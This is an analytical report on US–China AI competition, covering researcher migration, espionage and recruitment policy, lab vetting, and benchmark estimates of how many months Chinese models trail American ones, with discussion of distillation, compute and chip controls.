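Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment traced the 100 authors in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at an American institution that year. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Companies employed 41 of the 87, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms, which include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Another 40 were professors.

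With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who return could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified researchers by where their employer is headquartered, so some of the 87 may live in China. Everyone in the group had reached the United States by 2019, before the pandemic and the worst of the tension between the two countries, so a doctoral student who arrived in 2023 may decide differently.

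Newer figures conflict, partly because they describe different people. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reports that about four in five of the 6,700 Chinese nationals who received American research doctorates in the year to June 2024 said they intended to stay. It also cites a LinkedIn survey in which 59 percent of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students abroad planned to return, up from 38 percent a year earlier. That survey was not limited to students in the United States, and respondents may not act on their plans. The Economist's data track actual moves, and show that 28 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad were back in China in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019.

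Recruiters report a sharper rise among senior staff, with more than 30 high-level researchers moving from the United States to China in the 12 months to April 2026, compared with fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). Recruiters earn money from such moves, so they have a reason to make them sound normal. Even if the count is right, 30 people would be only 2 or 3 percent of the China-educated researchers in Ma and Yang's American sample, which is itself only part of the total.

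But a few of the returnees matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI. Liu (2026), in *The returnees*, lists several more recent moves:

- Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind who helped develop Gemini, joined ByteDance in 2025 and now leads research in its AI division.
- Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist.
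- Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026.

More people move to the United States than leave it, but most arrive as students, so few of their moves make the news. In Ma and Yang's sample, 2,300 people with first degrees from other countries worked in the United States, while 155 people with US first degrees had left. China had lost 1,847 people and gained 118. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had moved the other way.

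However, those figures don't distinguish returnees from people who never left. Yang has a Chinese first degree and works in China, so they would count him as someone who stayed. China is recruiting very few foreigners, but some of its own graduates are returning after training at American universities and companies.

### Files, know-how and people who stay

Linwei Ding copied documents, and xAI accused an engineer of copying its Grok files and taking them to OpenAI. Such copying is a crime regardless of the thief's nationality, and it leaves traces in a company's logs. A lab can make it harder without considering where its employees were born.

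A researcher who takes only what she remembers to a new employer usually breaks no law. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a lab in San Francisco can't stop her from joining ByteDance or Google. Her confidentiality agreement still applies, but the lab would have to prove that she disclosed a specific secret, which is difficult if her new employer is in Hangzhou.

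In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at a Singapore research institute, calls such unwritten knowledge "the tacit layer" and thinks it stops moving when students and mid-career engineers stop crossing borders. How much of it a given person brings is unknown. Tencent reports that work on its Hunyuan models picked up noticeably after Yao arrived, but he is also a talented researcher with a large budget, and nobody can separate the effect of his general ability from the effect of what he learned at OpenAI. His knowledge of OpenAI's plans will also go out of date, perhaps within months, but his ability to run a research team will not.

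High retention doesn't rule out espionage, because researchers who stay in American labs can leak too. A foreign intelligence service would usually prefer an insider who keeps her job, since she can keep supplying secrets. Still, high retention means that American employers get most of the value these researchers produce over their careers.

### Researchers who never needed the United States

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers through OpenAlex, an automated catalogue of research publications. OpenAlex had affiliations for 201 of them. Of those, 111 (55 percent) had only ever listed Chinese institutions. Another 49 had at some point listed an American one, 31 of them for a single year.

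The American connections in the study are uncertain. Its list of US institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a charity for infants and toddlers. It records one author as having spent more than a decade at Stony Brook University, which has long employed a climate scientist of the same name. It also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between the two countries, though the usual accounts of his career say he studied and worked only in China. OpenAlex probably merged different people who share a name, a mistake that would also produce stray one-year affiliations. The study can also miss time abroad, since someone who took an American master's degree without publishing would not appear to have left China. The 55 percent is therefore rough, but most of DeepSeek's authors would still be home-grown unless the study missed many such students.

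A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 with a US affiliation had more citations on average than the rest. Of the authors who had worked in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there.

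Zegart and Johnston conclude that American institutions train researchers and then fail to keep them, but their data can't support that. They started with people who had written papers for the Chinese company DeepSeek, so they were bound to find many who had returned to China, and their sample left out graduates who went to work for Google. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and found that 87 percent had remained. Both results can be right, because most Chinese researchers in the United States had probably stayed even though most DeepSeek authors who had been abroad had probably gone home.

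The evidence about the researchers who never left China is stronger, and it weakens the argument that China's progress depends on people trained by Americans. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China that distillation campaigns were serious and should be prevented, but that they don't fully explain the Chinese labs' progress, because the labs' published papers contain real innovations that American researchers recognise. A hiring ban in San Francisco would not have affected most of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. But they read American research, and some worked with colleagues who had been abroad, so their work was not independent of American ideas.

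### The case for restriction

People who want American labs to restrict Chinese-born staff partly cite the Chinese state's power over its citizens. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to support intelligence work. The state can also put pressure on people abroad through their families. In June 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father over to press him. An engineer with parents in Wuhan could face the same pressure, however loyal she is.

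That case shows that Chinese officials use relatives as leverage. It did not involve an AI lab, and prosecutors have not publicly shown that anyone at an AI lab gave up secrets under such pressure. The argument also applies to naturalised American citizens, who may have parents in Wuhan too. A lab that took it seriously would need to ask employees about their relatives rather than their citizenship, and give them a safe way to report threats, since an employee who expects to lose her job for reporting one has a strong reason to keep quiet.

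The case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, is closer to the labs' situation. Xu arranged for an engineer at the American jet engine maker GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing in 2017, then asked him for technical information. A court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022. His choice of a target with Chinese roots supports the restrictionists, but he was caught because that engineer cooperated with the FBI, which lured Xu to Belgium.

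Chinese recruitment programmes are another reason for concern. Mint reports that Shenzhen offers qualified returnees the equivalent of more than $700,000 in subsidies and that Shanghai's Pudong district offers top young scientists up to about $14.7 million in project funding. Ding applied to such a programme. Paying for expertise gained abroad gives applicants a reason to exaggerate what they can bring, and sometimes to bring more than they should. Yet accepting a grant to move home is legal, and many governments pay to attract scientists. The risk for a lab is an employee who secretly accepts an offer while still working there. The lab can address this by requiring staff to disclose outside positions and money from any source.

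Restrictionists also regard the dependence itself as the danger. If a third of leading US researchers have ties to China, Chinese intelligence has many people to approach. To illustrate the trade-off with an invented rate, suppose one in 500 of the 1,250 China-educated researchers in the 2025 American sample would pass on secrets. Removing all 1,250 would stop two or three thieves, but the country would also lose about 1,247 researchers who would have stolen nothing. Some of those would then work for Chinese companies, lawfully taking what they know with them.

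Supporters of restrictions can answer that if one of two thieves takes the weights of a model that automates AI research, the loss could exceed everything the other 1,247 would have contributed. That is a strong argument for restricting the few people with access to such weights, but a very weak one for restricting everyone else.

### Dependence and its costs

In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, Simon (2026) argues that restrictions weaken the American talent system more than they harm China. He describes a "capture effect" in which decades of American openness attracted high-performing Chinese students, whom American universities and companies then hired. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for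 at least five years.

Simon's argument rests on past gains, and a restrictionist might accept them but doubt that the future will be similar. A researcher who took an image-recognition technique back to Beijing in 2015 did the United States little harm, but the methods behind a model that speeds up AI research may be far more valuable. However, the United States also has more to lose now by driving researchers away, because Chinese labs can offer them frontier work and competitive pay.

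Excluding Chinese-born researchers has backfired badly before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the US government revoked his security clearance on suspicion of communism, and after five years of partial house arrest it let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. Chinese officials still use his story to recruit. Zhu Songchun, an AI scientist who returned to China in 2020 after 28 years in the United States, wept in public at a documentary about Qian, Liu reports. Zhu also gave a practical reason for returning, telling a friend that China gave him resources he could never have had in the United States.

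Qian's career alone is weak evidence for a general rule, and few researchers are as important as he was. Still, the US government delayed his departure so that his knowledge would go out of date, and the delay did not help, because China gained his ability to build an organisation.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft and economic espionage linked to China. Over time, prosecutors brought many cases against university scientists for failing to disclose Chinese positions or funding, rather than for theft.

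MIT Technology Review compiled a database of 77 cases in December 2021 and found that only about a quarter included a charge under the economic espionage law, and that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Many others were in China and never stood trial, which lowered that share. Several prominent cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022.

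In February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative. He had found no sign that prejudice had driven any decision to prosecute, but he thought that grouping cases by country had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. Supporters of the initiative reply that it produced real convictions, including those of Xu and of Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole coating formulas from Coca-Cola and other companies. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a similar programme, but it did not become law. Prosecutors have brought strong cases without one, including the case against Ding, whom they charged in 2024.

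The initiative frightened far more people than it charged. In a parallel effort, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, investigated hundreds of scientists over undisclosed Chinese ties. Mint describes the case of one of them, Lu Wuyuan, an American citizen and tenured professor at the University of Maryland. Lu said his university had known about and encouraged his work with Chinese institutions. After two years of investigation, he resigned and moved to Fudan University in Shanghai. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government.

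Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports a Stanford study in which the number of ethnically Chinese scientists in all fields who moved from overseas to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. An earlier Stanford brief estimated that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

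The timing fits the initiative, but it also fits other causes. Returns to China were increasing long before 2018, Chinese universities were hiring more people at better salaries, and the pandemic disrupted careers and travel from 2020. There was no comparable exodus in the AI sample, where ten researchers left in six years. AI researchers may have had better reasons to stay than biologists, since American companies were paying them very high salaries and few of them depended on the federal grants that drew investigators' attention.

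Restrictions on entry probably now matter more for AI than prosecutions. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. Ma wants the administration to revoke it, because fast progress at the American frontier depends largely on researchers from China. The Trump administration has also added a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. Tsinghua University reports that the share of its engineers who apply to American institutions fell from 50 percent before 2020 to 20 percent in 2026, according to InfoCom. The Hoover Institution warns that visa restrictions could speed up China's own training of researchers and reduce American influence over them.

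### Vetting people for what they can reach

Labs have taken measures narrower than a general ban on Chinese-born researchers, as the make-up of their teams shows. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more closely because of Chinese espionage, and in 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could discuss or see its most sensitive projects. In 2024, Microsoft offered several hundred engineers in China relocation to other countries.

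US federal law forbids private employers to discriminate by national origin, and a separate statute protects citizens, refugees and most permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship status. But a company that shows controlled technology to a Chinese national on a work visa counts as exporting it to China under US export rules, and may need a licence. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a complaint that it had gone too far in checking workers' status to comply with the export rules.

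Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for strict vetting would go further, and the natural model is the government's security clearance. Investigators consider relatives abroad, debts and foreign travel case by case, but clearances normally go only to citizens and can take many months. Requiring them across a whole lab would remove much of its research staff. The requirement would affect few careers if it covered only people who can read a weights file and that group were limited to a few dozen, as some of RAND's experts recommended.

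The same approach works less well for algorithmic insights, because many more people need to know them and those who understand them best are often people a nationality rule would exclude. A lab could compartmentalise its research, or accept that departing staff will take some knowledge with them and rely on being faster. Neither choice requires a view about Chinese-born people as a group, and both apply equally to an American engineer who sells secrets for money. Most of the security measures in RAND's reports apply to everyone for the same reason. The remaining case for considering nationality is that the Chinese government can put more pressure on its own citizens, which justifies closer checks on access to the most sensitive material but little else.

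### China's own restrictions

Beijing also worries about losing people. According to Liu, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities have advised leading AI experts since early 2025 not to travel to the United States, citing national security and the risk of leaks.

The pressure became more formal with Manus, an AI company founded in China that moved to Singapore in July 2025 and closed its Chinese operations. A source close to the company told Liu's newspaper that it left partly because Washington was scrutinising an investment by the American venture capital firm Benchmark, and partly because Anthropic had cut off Chinese users of Claude, which Manus relied on. Late that year, Meta reportedly wanted to buy Manus. Chinese regulators opened an investigation and reportedly barred the chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. They believed the company had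 harmed national interests by taking 40 core engineers and related data abroad.

Another company, MiroMind, had arranged Japanese and Singaporean work visas for some of its Chinese researchers so that they could use computing power overseas. After it received a regulatory warning in March 2026, its backer, Chen Tianqiao, separated its Chinese and global businesses, banned them from sharing code and cut back the movement of staff. InfoCom reports that Beijing has since adopted rules that allow it to bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they breach export controls in a way that threatens national industrial or technological security.

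Dai Mingjie, a policy researcher at South China University of Technology, calls these controls "defensive and limited". Ma considers them risky and thinks China will keep more talent with rewards than with threats. The controls also complicate recruitment. In April 2026, when Meta announced it would lay off 10 percent of its staff, Allen Sun, a Beijing headhunter, booked a trip to Menlo Park, where Meta is based, and some of his clients let him promise pay that matched or exceeded Silicon Valley's. A researcher considering one of those offers must now also ask whether she would be free to leave China again.

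## How far behind are Chinese models, and how much of the catching up is due to leakage?

On most independent tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 are four to eight months behind the best American models on sale. They come closest on well-known public benchmarks and do worse on long or unfamiliar tasks. Chinese labs do this with perhaps a tenth of the compute of their leading American competitors, so other factors must be helping them. Leakage is probably one of these, but no published study appears to have measured how much it contributes.

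### Turning scores into months

Most estimates start from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that every model attempts. The analyst takes a Chinese model's score and looks up when an American model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model from June 2026, scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best American model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. The 3.4 months is the age of the American result that Zhipu matched, and Zhipu could need much longer to reach 60.

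Chinese and US models rarely have exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing a Chinese model with the nearest higher-scoring US model underestimates the lag, while using the nearest lower-scoring one overestimates it, and prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's scores and compare the lines.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6. That puts it between Gemini 2.5 Pro from March and OpenAI's o3 from April, so it was about eight months behind. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the score is 141.0 to 147.2, which is consistent with a lag of anywhere from five or six months to almost a year. A difference of a month or two between two estimates therefore means very little.

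The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, slightly less than o3 had scored three months before. The flagship models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released over the next five months did no better, while the best American score rose from 147.4 (Grok 4, in July) to 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro, in November). The Chinese lag roughly doubled as a result. The blogger thezvi observes in *On Kimi K3* that China looks one day further behind every day until it releases a new model, and then seems to catch up. Headlines about China closing the gap tend to appear at those moments. An average is safer than a single measurement, and Epoch's average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

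Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag for open-weight models, and most of the best of these are Chinese. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January. But Epoch AI also found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points takes about seven months. American scores rise in jumps, so a Chinese model can match an American one from four months ago and still have seven months of average progress to make up. Alibaba also keeps its best models closed, so the open-weight lag isn't quite the same as the Chinese lag.

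Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look very small. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent early in the year, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ* (2026). But a percentage gap in scores doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time. On Epoch's index, where the leading models score over 150, a gap of 3 percent would be about five points, or four months of American progress. The VietnamPlus article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thinks China is two or three months behind.

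### Familiar tests and unseen ones

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of how the estimated gap depends on the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

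CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. This puts 35 models on one scale, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

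| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Visual puzzles, unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Translating programs, unpublished (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

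V4 is close on the first three and far behind on the last three. DeepSeek may have trained its model with the public tests in mind, which it couldn't do with unpublished ones. The public tests may also have become too easy to separate good models from better ones, since no model can score above 100 percent. CAISI's results don't show which explanation is right. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead of China, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

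The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a smaller lag in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with earlier American models on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before, and V4 Pro matched one from five months before. Both models also attempted a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best American model even when it came out, so the institute's headline range of four to seven months understates V4 Pro's lag.

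The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. It warned that this might not continue, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since brought some of the largest jumps it had seen. A later test suggests that the warning was sensible, because on 16 October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index.

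All these comparisons use release dates, which favour whoever releases faster. If an American lab spends three months testing a finished model and a Chinese lab spends two weeks, release dates would understate the gap between them by two and a half months. thezvi thinks DeepSeek's haste made it look less far behind in early 2025 than it was. A lab whose models speed up AI research would gain its lead even earlier, when it starts using them internally.

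| Who estimated it | When | What trailed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, five fields | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | Open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
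| UK AISI, hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, dozens of tests | Late 2026 | Best Chinese models | 6.5 months |

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI conceded that its Kimi K3 model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model, overall, even though Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at the highest effort setting. Some results made the American lead look almost erased at first. K3 ranked first on a popular leaderboard for website code, and Axios wrote that China had erased the lead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Moonshot's model card lists K3 at 93.5 percent, Fable 5 at 92.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.1 percent. It also lists GLM-5.2 at 91.2 percent, so this test hardly separates any of them.

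Independent testers found a wider gap in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 strong on short, self-contained tasks, which fits the pattern that Chinese models fall further behind as tasks get longer.

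K3 was also weak in mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that its weaknesses in hacking and mathematics could both be signs of distillation. The argument is stronger for hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI block dangerous hacking requests, so a lab that trained on their models' answers would have few hacking examples to learn from, and the testers had switched off these blocks in the American models they compared with K3. But American models answer mathematics questions, and the distillation experiments found the largest gains in mathematics. A lab short of compute would probably also do badly on the longest and hardest tasks even if it had distilled nothing.

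thezvi guesses that K3 was about six months behind overall and at least four. One check on this is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and which K3 had not matched by mid-July. A preliminary and unofficial ECI score put K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, exactly on the line through earlier Chinese models. thezvi thinks K3's size explains much of its quality. At 2.8 trillion parameters it is the largest open-weight model so far, and it may not be much better than one would expect from a Kimi model of that size.

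The White House said of K3 that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 and used restricted Nvidia chips. If distilling Fable 5 had given Moonshot a large one-off boost, K3 should have landed above the Chinese trend. It didn't, so any such boost was probably small or made up for a loss somewhere else. But the trend can't rule out a steady contribution from distillation, because the alleged campaigns go back to at least late 2024 and so cover most of the models that set the trend. The claim about chips fits K3's size better, because training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a great deal of compute.

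Moonshot credits its own engineering for K3's capabilities. It redesigned how the model passes information along a text and between layers, and the model uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts for each token. Moonshot says these changes, together with better training methods and data, gave K3 about 2.5 times as much capability from the same compute as Kimi K2, released about a year earlier. That is roughly the normal pace, since the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. If Moonshot's figure is right, its engineering kept it level with the field rather than helping it to catch up. Other researchers can test Moonshot's claim, unlike the White House's, because Moonshot published K3's weights, technical report and some of its software.

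### Making up for a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) starts from the fact that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Amodei's estimate that the cost of a given level of quality falls fourfold a year gives a rough idea of how far behind that should leave them. A lab with C times less compute but the same methods would reach the leader's level

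12 × ln C / ln 4

months later. For C = 10 that is 20 months. A lag of seven months is what one would expect from a lab with a little under half the leader's compute, so the Chinese labs seem to have found a further factor of four or five somewhere.

That figure could be far off, because compute predicts scores only loosely. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used about 100 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for the July 2025 Qwen3, yet Grok 4 scored only two points higher. People have nonetheless offered six explanations for the factor.

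Epoch calls the evidence on distillation patchy but thinks it weakly suggests that distilling lets a lab train with several times less compute. For example, Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit. If the true saving were threefold, the formula above would make distillation worth more than nine months.

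Estimates for Moonshot's K3 suggest that distillation contributed much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated from K3's ability to do mathematics without writing out its working that its pre-training was about eight months behind. thezvi guesses that the finished model is six months behind. If distillation mainly helps after pre-training, then distillation and everything else Moonshot did at that stage together closed the gap by about two months. Both readings are crude, and the difference between them shows how little anyone knows. If the labs don't publish a comparison of models trained with and without answers from American models, outsiders could compare the accused labs with ByteDance and Tencent, which no US company or agency has publicly accused. If those two kept pace with the rest on similar hardware, distillation would look less important.

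**Published research and reverse engineering.** A lab can often copy an idea without seeing any secrets. After Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. It scored 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, possibly with half the compute. Several labs also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch doubts that copying explains much of the Chinese labs' success, because American labs copy too, and because MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying worked perfectly. One could measure how much copying contributed by comparing how long Chinese labs took to adopt methods that American labs had published with how long they took to adopt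 methods that American labs had kept secret. If the delays were similar, secrecy did little to slow the Chinese labs.

American open-weight models probably contribute little to the best Chinese models today. In August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 on Epoch's index, below the 145.3 that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 had reached the month before. Researchers can check whether a Chinese model with published weights was built from an American one, because it would usually share the American model's structure and many of its weight values. Moonshot's K3 has its own architecture, but part of it is a version of an attention method that DeepSeek invented, so Moonshot is also learning from its Chinese competitors' releases.

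80,000 Hours argues that China keeps up only with American help, and estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Chinese labs have bought American chips legally, rented them in other countries and allegedly smuggled them. Epoch thinks the overall gap in compute hasn't changed much, and that this is why the gap in capability hasn't either. Smuggling chips doesn't leak an American lab's knowledge, so if chips explain most of how China keeps up, guarding the labs' secrets would have done little to lengthen the US lead. Measuring how much chips contributed would require knowing which chips trained which model. Some of that information could come from cloud companies' customer records and customs investigations, and the rest from the labs' own accounts of their training runs.

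**Home-grown talent.** DeepSeek's researchers, most of whom trained in China, have invented methods that others now use. However, Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks Americans overrate China's talent advantage. She notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025 and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Epoch also notes that the transformer, the laws that relate a model's size to its performance, and reasoning models all came from companies with plenty of compute. Independent researchers could estimate how much of the catching up is due to Chinese talent by adding Chinese methods to a model of their own and measuring the improvement.

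Following costs less than leading, because the leader has to pay for the experiments that fail, while a follower knows from the leader's product that a capability is achievable. But even a lab that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. The shortest Chinese lag Epoch has recorded is four months, only slightly longer.

The French company Mistral can read the same papers as Chinese labs, buy chips freely and hire from American labs, yet its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 in May 2025, when Qwen3 had already scored 139.4. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and Medium 3 may not have been Mistral's best effort. K3's unofficial score also put it ahead of the best models from Google, Meta and SpaceX. If catching up were easy for everyone, these companies should have done better, so the Chinese labs are probably good at it or have help that the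 others lack.

The catching up can't simply be divided among these factors, because each makes the others more useful. Distillation works better on a strong base model, and a lab needs chips and skilled engineers to build one. The percentage attributed to leakage would therefore depend on which other factors were held constant.

The autumn of 2026 offers a partial test, because two of the supposed sources of help have become harder to use. Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation from the end of August, and the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips in November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months as a result. If it does, the timing alone won't show which measure caused it, but the effects should differ. Losing Claude's reasoning should first affect new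 models' programming and multi-step reasoning, especially at the labs that relied on Claude most. A chip shortage should later limit the size of the next generation of models, including those from ByteDance and Tencent.

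## Could the United States have secured its lead?

The United States probably could not have secured a two-year lead, the length Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted, but it might have kept a longer one than the four to eight months by which Chinese models now trail. How much longer depends on what has been holding China back. Aschenbrenner expected the lead to rest mostly on secrets, while Dario Amodei thought it rested on chips. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that nobody could have secured the lead, because knowledge about AI spreads too easily.

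### Better-kept secrets

Restated in hindsight, Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast is that China would have had to work out much more for itself if American labs had isolated their research networks, vetted their staff and checked their customers properly from 2023. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. The company says distillers extracted far less of Claude's reasoning after it tightened its checks, so it could presumably have prevented much of the summer's distillation by acting earlier.

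Chinese labs have averaged seven months behind US labs. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, their shortage of compute should have left them about 20 months behind. If leaks accounted for the whole difference, stopping the leaks would have nearly tripled the US lead.

Leaks almost certainly don't account for all of China's progress in AI, since Chinese labs also learn from published papers and do their own research. Reasoning models are a good example. They were the main answer to the shortage of internet text for training, and the solution to that shortage was what Aschenbrenner most wanted to keep secret. DeepSeek described the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1 in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner's essay and seven months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Perfect security at the San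 Francisco labs would not have kept that algorithm from DeepSeek, though it might have delayed other parts of the work.

### Fewer chips for China

Epoch AI attributes the stable gap in capability to a stable gap in compute, which supports Amodei's view that the lead rests on chips. At the same fourfold annual rate, halving a rival's compute sets it back by 12 × ln 2 / ln 4 = 6 months. To push China back by another year, the United States would have to cut Chinese compute to a quarter of its present level, or quadruple its own while China's stood still. Chinese labs have stayed closer than this formula predicts, so six months per halving probably overstates the effect of the controls.

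If chips were what the United States needed to protect, it did not protect them consistently either. It approved large sales of H200s to Chinese companies, and for years it left remote access to advanced chips largely open. By the formula, a purchase that doubled a lab's compute would shorten the US lead by about as much as the entire lead most tests now find.

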